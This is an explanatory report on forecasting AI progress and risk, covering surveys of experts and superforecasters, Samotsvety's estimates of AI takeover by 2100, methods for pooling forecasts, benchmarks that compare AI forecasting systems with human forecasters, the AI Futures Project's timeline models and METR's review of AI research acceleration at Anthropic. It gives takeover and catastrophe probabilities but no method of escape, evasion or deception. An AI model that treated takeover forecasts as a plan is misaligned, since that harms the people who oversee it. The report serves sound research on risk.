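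Selection may have mattered more in the 2022 tournament, where 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The movement has worried about AI for years, so part of the difference between the two groups' risk estimates may reflect who accepted the invitation. Forecasting skill doesn't explain the difference. As a reader points out in a comment on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, thirteen forecasters from Samotsvety, who also have strong records, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13 percent for catastrophe, because a takeover need not kill anyone, but the gap is too wide for definitions alone to explain.

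### What a median hides

A single median can describe a group that agrees or one that is split down the middle. To tell the two apart, Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' ranges for each question and divided the total spread into two parts:

Total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts

Across the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the spread and the experts' own uncertainty for 49 percent. In a hypothetical case, if one expert expects a value of 10 and another expects 30, each with a standard deviation of 5, the variance within each forecast is 25 and the variance between them is 100, so disagreement makes up 80 percent of the total. The median is 20, which both experts consider unlikely.

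In Wave 2, for instance, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems. But a quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less, and another quarter gave 81 percent or more. Some of them interpreted the question differently. Optimists counted any meaningful help from AI, while skeptics counted only contributions that people could not have made without it. Some skeptics also gave low chances for 2027 and 2030 because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which is unrelated to AI's ability.

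Other disagreements were about substance. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey on the economy, traced most of the disagreement among experts to differing views on what highly capable AI would do, rather than on how fast AI would progress.

The minority view can also turn out to be better. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33 percent on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

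For rare disasters, the choice between a median and an average can matter more than any disagreement the forecasters debated. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. In the first stage, one superforecaster said 21.9 percent. In a group of about 80, that answer alone raises the average to more than a quarter of a percent, over 2,000 times the median. One careless answer can therefore determine the average. The median, however, would stay the same even if the most worried third of the group became convinced that disaster was near. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to see the whole range of answers.

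## Professional forecasting teams, platforms and AI forecasting systems

Foundations and government offices can hire forecasters to answer their own questions about AI. Until recently, this meant paying a team of people. By 2026, several companies sold forecasts by AI systems for a few dollars each, and two long-running tests compared such systems with the best human forecasters.

### How a client commissions a forecast

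The first step in a commissioned forecast is to turn the client's concern, usually a worry or a decision, into a question with a definite answer and a date. For example, a client who asks whether a project will "end the common cold" has to choose between counting colds and counting the people who catch them. The forecasters then research the question and answer it separately, and the team combines their answers into one number. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, this can take a human team weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions do it.

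Samotsvety's AI estimates of September 2022 are a well-known example. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, sent the team three questions and its own definition of AGI, which was roughly AI that transforms the world as much as cheap systems able to replace all human labor would. A reader of a book review by Eli Lifland asked for two more estimates, on transformative AI and AI takeover. Lifland surveyed the team and published all five results. Eleven members answered, five of whom had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining.

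| Question | All 11 | The five less involved in effective altruism | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The first two rows assume that no other catastrophe comes first. The five members with weaker ties to effective altruism thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole team did, so their lower estimate of takeover reflects less worry about what AGI would do, not doubt that it will arrive. But the group is very small, and if Lifland dropped its highest and lowest answers, as he did for the full team, the 14 percent is based on only three people's answers.

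### Combining the answers

For each question, Lifland removed the single most extreme answer at each end and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 25 percent chance has odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. For n answers:

Pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

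Suppose five forecasters answer 3, 10, 25, 50 and 90 percent. Dropping the 3 and the 90 leaves odds of 1/9, 1/3 and 1. Their product is 1/27, and its cube root is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25 percent. A simple average of all five answers would be about 36 percent.

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than a simple average to very confident forecasts. If one person says 10 percent and a better-informed person says 1 in 1,000, the simple average is about 5 percent. If the second person says 1 in 10,000 instead, the simple average is still about 5 percent, so most of that person's information is lost. The geometric mean of odds drops from 1.04 percent to 0.33 percent.

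The same sensitivity can be dangerous. If one surveyor gives a balcony a 50 percent chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a billion, the pooled answer is about 1 in 32,000, but it would still be unsafe to stand on the balcony. When forecasters disagree this much, one of them may be wrong, and a simple average takes better account of that possibility. Samotsvety's range of 3 to 91.5 percent is much narrower but poses a similar problem.

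In practice, the method used to average forecasts usually matters little. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the simple average. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped much more, lowering the geometric mean's score to 0.116.

### How much the team's record supports its AI estimates

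Samotsvety's authority comes from its tournament results. CSET-Foretell, later renamed INFER, ranked teams by their Brier scores relative to those of other participants, with lower scores being better. In 2021, Samotsvety Forecasting scored −3.259, while the second-best team scored −0.889 and a group of "Pro Forecasters" scored −0.267. The founders earned most of that record, but those who joined later also had good results. On another platform, Good Judgment Open, the twelve members with listed scores had Brier scores 18 to 37 percent below the median.

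Some of this success was probably luck. The founders invited people because they had scored well, and people chosen that way tend to do a little worse afterward. Other members joined through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group toward effective altruism. Most importantly, the tournaments covered near-term events, so they did not test forecasts about 2100.

Readers also could not tell why one member said 3 percent and another 91.5, because Lifland did not have time to publish the reasoning behind the numbers. Most members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on the danger from AI, which the team discussed section by section over several weekly meetings, and about five had some expertise in AI. Lifland put the probability of takeover at 35 percent, but thought further reflection could move his estimate to anywhere between 10 and 90 percent.

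At the time, the crowd on Metaculus put the risk at 2 to 2.5 percent, about a tenth of Samotsvety's figure. Lifland blamed the platform's incentives, which reward people for forecasting on many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus is also open to anyone with an account. Its figure came from a series about global catastrophes, so the two groups were answering different questions.

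Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated for months and still ended up near 2 percent. Samotsvety's members had studied the case for worry more closely than most forecasters, but they were also more likely to know and like the people who made it. The numbers alone don't show whether their study or these social ties mattered more.

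### Other teams for hire

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts to governments, charities and companies, grew out of a research project that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project won a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, named the most accurate 2 percent each year "superforecasters", and put them in teams the following year.

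Metaculus has a similar group, its Pro Forecasters, whom clients can hire. Clients can also pay Metaculus to run a public tournament or a private version of the platform. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is the successor to INFER, the platform on which Samotsvety became known. It is a small source of public questions. In 2024, a question bank for testing AI systems included 18 questions from RAND's platform and 722 from Metaculus.

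Little commissioned forecasting on AI is public. Google DeepMind has used superforecasters to predict the risks from one of its models, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the results of its panel. But most forecasts that superforecasters make for clients stay private, so outsiders can't check their accuracy. The best public evidence of the teams' accuracy now comes from contests with AI forecasting systems.

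### How ForecastBench compares AI systems with people

Language models are hard to test on past events because their training data may cover those events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks.

Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI developers get 24 hours to submit their forecasts, and the original sets had 1,000 questions so that nobody could answer them by hand in that time. In 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of them. The superforecasters clearly beat the best AI system, which was about as accurate as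 the public.

The institute has not collected new superforecaster forecasts since then, so current AI systems answer different questions from the ones the people answered. To compare them, it corrects each score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formulas:

Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

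Adjusted Brier index = 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score)

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.15. A forecaster who scores 0.08 on an easy question (difficulty 0.05) gets an adjusted score of 0.18. One who scores 0.25 on a hard question (difficulty 0.30) gets 0.10, which is better despite the larger error. The index, which the leaderboard adopted in March 2026, converts the adjusted score to a scale where higher is better and 100 is perfect.

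AI systems steadily narrowed the gap with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). On the newer index, where higher is better, those scores would be about 68 and 72.

A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system that it called indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 to their 0.111. That test used questions that had already resolved, and the system could search the web. The developers tried to block later information but still found some in 1.65 percent of the search results. A test on live questions avoided this leakage, but it had only 64 questions and did not include superforecasters.

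The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provided stronger evidence in July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

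The institute tested whether each system differed from the superforecasters by more than chance would explain. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41 percent of the time. For xAI and DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to show a difference, but noisy data also produce high p-values, so there could still be a real gap in either direction. The institute warned that its comparison with the forecasts from 2024 grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

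### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied the same month in *Not So Fast*. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of its points are sound.

The company first objected to the human forecasts used in the comparison. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas the company's paying clients get teams that discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. In experiments during the original Good Judgment Project, teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench therefore compares the latest AI systems with people who were not using their best methods.

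Good Judgment also thought the questions too easy to answer from data. Even some "market" questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, depend mainly on statistics that a computer can look up. Decision makers tend to ask about new situations with little data. Some superforecasters had made similar points in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many who expected an early win also thought it would mean little. One noted that with so many systems tested every two weeks, a system would eventually win by luck.

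A more serious problem is that AI systems can see the current market price on market questions and copy it. That price is already a good human forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was mostly repeating them. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system can therefore match superforecasters on these questions without adding any information beyond the market price. That ability would be little help to a client whose question has no market.

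Good Judgment's own counterexample is weaker. It comes from a Financial Times comparison of an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI relied heavily on market prices and only matched their accuracy, while Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters gave a 100 percent chance of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. But a correct forecast of 92 percent has a Brier score of 0.0064, only slightly worse than the score of zero for a correct forecast of 100 percent. The Federal Reserve also makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the comparison covers few forecasts.

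### FutureEval and its live human team

Metaculus runs a test that avoids the outdated human baseline. *FutureEval* describes tournaments in which developers enter forecasting programs, or bots, for prizes worth $175,000 a year. Each season, Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see their forecasts.

In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not affect the choice. It then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two. For such a question, the bot team's score is:

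Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 70 percent and the Pros 80 percent, the bots score about −13. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
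| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

The bots showed no clear improvement relative to the Pros over the first four seasons. The gap then almost disappeared, and the change between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be explained by luck. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, analyzes the spring results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports a remaining gap of 0.26 points with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so there is no evidence that either team was better. The small gain since spring was also not significant (p = 0.784).

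Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Bots also vary widely in quality, so a client who picks one at random is unlikely to get expert results. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best bots had been two years earlier.

These results weaken Good Judgment's case. In July, the company pointed out that the Pros led every Metaculus comparison "by a large margin", but that stopped being true with the spring analysis. FutureEval pools current human forecasts, and people write its questions. It doesn't reproduce the long discussions and repeated updates that Good Judgment considers essential, and its questions resolve within months. On short-term questions, though, the best AI systems have now been about as accurate as the best people in two tests with different weaknesses.

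### The companies that sell AI forecasts

Most of the leading AI forecasting systems come from startups, including FutureSearch, Preseen, Mantic and Cassi AI. These startups usually build on models from the large AI companies and add software that directs the research, runs several attempts and combines the results. Metaculus has estimated that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots made the top ten.

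Astral Codex Ten tried FutureSearch's system on a question about a project to prevent respiratory infections, asking how likely it is that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The system produced an estimate of 7 percent, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement suggests that the systems reason much as a skilled person would, but nobody can check the forecasts against the outcome until 2040.

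The companies also point to profits. One founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Stories like this are weak evidence that the systems have better judgment than people, because a bot can find hundreds of small pricing mistakes that no person has time to look for, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk.

Tournaments open to both people and bots are a better guide. Preseen came third in Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, behind two people. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in late August, including first. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

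Researchers have started to use AI forecasting systems alongside human panels. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of experts and the Metaculus community. It also publishes the AI systems' reasons, whereas Samotsvety did not publish its own for its 2022 estimates.

### Questions that nobody has tested well

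Clients often ask conditional questions, which are about what would happen if they did something, such as how many burglaries a city would have next year if it hired 500 more police officers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) took up the subject in November. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. A new test was under way.

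Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about cause and effect. A city may hire more police because crime is already rising, so a high number of burglaries after the hiring would not show that the police caused them. Nobody can rerun the year without the new officers to check. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This lets them score causal forecasts, though skill in a game may not carry over to cities.

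Long-range forecasts take years to check, whether people or machines make them. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but the first of those answers are not due until 2034. In response to a question from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI systems FutureSearch and Preseen put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with technical checks on data centers, at 1 percent and 2.2 percent. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, supports such a treaty and decided that the question was too unusual for the systems' record to apply. He may be right, but anyone who dislikes a long-range forecast can make the same objection. The record is also a weaker guide to questions about AI progress, which skilled people and AI systems have both tended to underestimate.

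It's also unclear how much better AI forecasters can get. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how predictable such events are, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. The results so far fit this view, but they also fit the view that AI is improving steadily and is only now passing the human level. Another year or two of tournaments should show which view is right.

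### What is left for human teams

For short-term questions with plenty of public data, human teams will struggle to justify their price. An equally accurate AI system can answer in minutes, and clients can afford to ask it again when the news changes. De Neufville thinks this speed and low cost matter more than accuracy. A single probability is rarely enough for decision makers to know what to do. They also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances, and assembling people to work through every alternative is often too slow and expensive.

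Good Judgment already uses AI to draft questions and write reports but keeps people involved in all its client work. It says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in that work, though it admits that the sample is small. Tests of AI forecasting also create some demand for human forecasters, because they require fresh human forecasts for comparison.

The case for using human teams is strongest on conditional questions, where AI systems have done worse, and in new situations with little data. Neither human forecasters nor AI systems have a track record on questions like those Samotsvety answered in 2022, about AI takeover or AGI by 2100. Clients who pay for such a forecast should insist on seeing the reasons, because these are the only part anyone can check before the date arrives.

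## The AI Futures Project's scenarios and timeline model

The AI Futures Project explains its forecasts in more detail than most groups. Besides its scenarios, it publishes a timeline model on a website where anyone can change the inputs and see how the forecast dates change. In November 2026, after a report on progress inside Anthropic, the project's forecasters concluded that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

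### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the first ending, companies race ahead. The team later added a more hopeful branch, the "slowdown", which starts from roughly the same premises.

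The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. Many details are specific enough to check. For instance, OpenBrain's Agent-1 model takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 200 times as much as GPT-4.

Writing a scenario in chronological order has an advantage over listing separate forecasts, because each event needs a cause in the period before. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely, as with the steps in Carlsmith's calculation. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled that he and his coauthors assigned a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop, since any specific answer would have been unlikely.

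The method can also make a scenario move too fast. A step that will most likely take three months could take three years, but it can't finish more than three months early. A writer who always picks the most likely length for the next step leaves out long delays, so the ending comes too early. The authors' medians were later than 2027, the year they considered most likely. A scenario like this is best read as a claim about the order of events and their rough pace.

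### How METR measures time horizons

To date the automation of coding, the project started from METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Systems fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × d))

Here d is how many times the task's length must double to equal the system's time horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, d is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. If k is 0.6 and the horizon is five hours, then d is 2.3 for a one-hour task and the chance of success is 80 percent. The system therefore has an "80 percent time horizon" of one hour. The AI Futures Project uses this stricter measure.

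METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons on the revised set of tasks grew about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6.

Kokotajlo himself has pointed out weaknesses in the measure. More skilled people tended to do the longer tasks, so the times are not fully comparable. Because of how METR fits the curve, a system that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon. The tests also cost more as the tasks get longer, and he worried that METR would have to stop by 2027.

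Time horizons also depend heavily on the type of task. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, puts the horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks. It puts the horizon on tasks picked at random inside AI companies two or three times lower than on METR's. A system with a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 100-hour tasks when the results are easy to check, but only tasks of about two hours when they are picked at random inside AI companies.

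### titotal's critique of the original model

The model published with *AI 2027* forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's whole coding staff much faster. One version started from an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes, which doubled in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to steady doubling and to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. Lifland assumed a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years.

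In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym worked through the code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, showed that the superexponential curve nearly fixed the answer in advance. The time it takes to complete n doublings is:

Time = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total time never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are needed. Going from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If AI in 2025 could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks, which are 60 billion times shorter, it would need 52 doublings, but these would take just under 45 months, only eight months longer. A Reddit user ran the full simulation from that absurd starting point, and its most likely date was still in mid-2026.

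The forecasters had also given no range of uncertainty for the 10 percent figure, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. They had supported the curve partly by noting that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but this was evidence against the curve. If older models were released longer after training, the gaps between training dates were longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower.

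Lifland read the critique before publication and agreed with parts of it. The team removed the argument about release dates and admitted that a graph it had posted did not show a typical run of the model. Lifland still defended the superexponential curve, arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upward. That is a reasonable argument for an eventual bend, but it doesn't justify this particular curve or its timing.

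### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the project replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses projections of a leading company's computing power and human staff to simulate how quickly its AI improves. It measures improvement in effective compute, which combines training compute with progress in software. Because many inputs are uncertain, the team runs the model many times with values drawn from ranges. The team says that only some of the values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

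| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI does all AI research as well as the best people, so human researchers are no longer needed |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI is further ahead of the company's best researcher than that person is of its median one, by a factor of two |
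| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is further ahead of the best people than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model links these milestones through a feedback loop. AI that writes code lets researchers set up experiments faster. More experiments lead to better software, which raises effective compute and produces better AI. That AI is better at coding and at "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. A limited supply of chips for experiments slows the loop, and so does the growing difficulty of finding good ideas as researchers use up the easy ones.

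Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each instead takes 20 percent longer than the one before, ten take 13 years. When the team considered improvements in research taste alone, doublings got slower in the median case but faster in 38 percent of simulations. In the full model, growing computing power speeds up the slow case.

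With Lifland's median values, the old model could give January 2027 as the arrival date for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. About two years of the difference came from a smaller estimate of how much AI helps research before that point. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated the help from intermediate systems. Limits on computing power for experiments and slower projected growth in chips and staff each added about a year. Other revised estimates added the remaining year. The team's published breakdown shows that changes to a model's structure can move a forecast by five years without much new evidence about AI.

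The new model has 33 adjustable values. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight and gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research. Research output rises at least 300-fold by 2035 in most of its simulations. Much of the larger model's detail is therefore unnecessary for someone who only wants a rough date, although both models assume that current trends in computing power and algorithms broadly continue.

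### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the team added two alternatives to the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the original method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upward.

One alternative uses the leading company's yearly revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team extends that relationship and guesses what a company's revenue will be when it first has an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips the company sets aside for customers.

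The team prefers to use the coding speedup, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. A speedup of 1 means no help at all, so the team assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially:

Months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final speedup − 1) / (current speedup − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values were a current speedup of 2, a final speedup of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The speedup minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

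His starting value was a compromise between very different measurements. A METR study had found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

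The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. The team adjusted this to about 3.5 months because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey in a February 2026 risk report and judged that the results provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. The doubling time is unaffected if staff always exaggerate by the same factor, but growth looks faster than it is if they exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic.

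Each forecaster then weighted the three methods in the full model and adjusted the result using their own judgment. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up progress along the way. Brendan Halstead joined the other two forecasters for this update.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
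| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the key values for every method himself and all three use the same projection of effective compute.

### How the forecasts moved

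The team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table shows medians for AGI, which the project defines as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The April 2026 figures come from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the rest come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
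|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | (published with *AI 2027*) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events moving slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model |
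| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |

Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date, but they compared his old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. His median had moved by two to three years. Some also attributed the dates on the model's website to him, but those dates came from Lifland's values.

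Lifland has usually set his dates for coding automation later than his models' results, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In April 2025, the model's estimate for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and his was 2030. This adjustment was sensible, given the errors found afterward.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. METR's revised test and results from new models both pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This reduction was his judgment of what the target means rather than a measurement. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, the reduction alone moves his forecast date about six months earlier.

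The August update brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward again, from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. The team also estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest change came after METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

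The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Unreleased models also matter, because public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

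METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. At the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check this estimate well. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. In a companion review (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

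In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but was not involved in the report, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Capabilities depend on training compute and better software. Suppose each had supplied half of past progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Software progress needs researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers get faster, they must work 3², or nine, times as fast. Cotra's range for this step was four to nine. She then raised the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about twelve.

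### The November 2026 forecast

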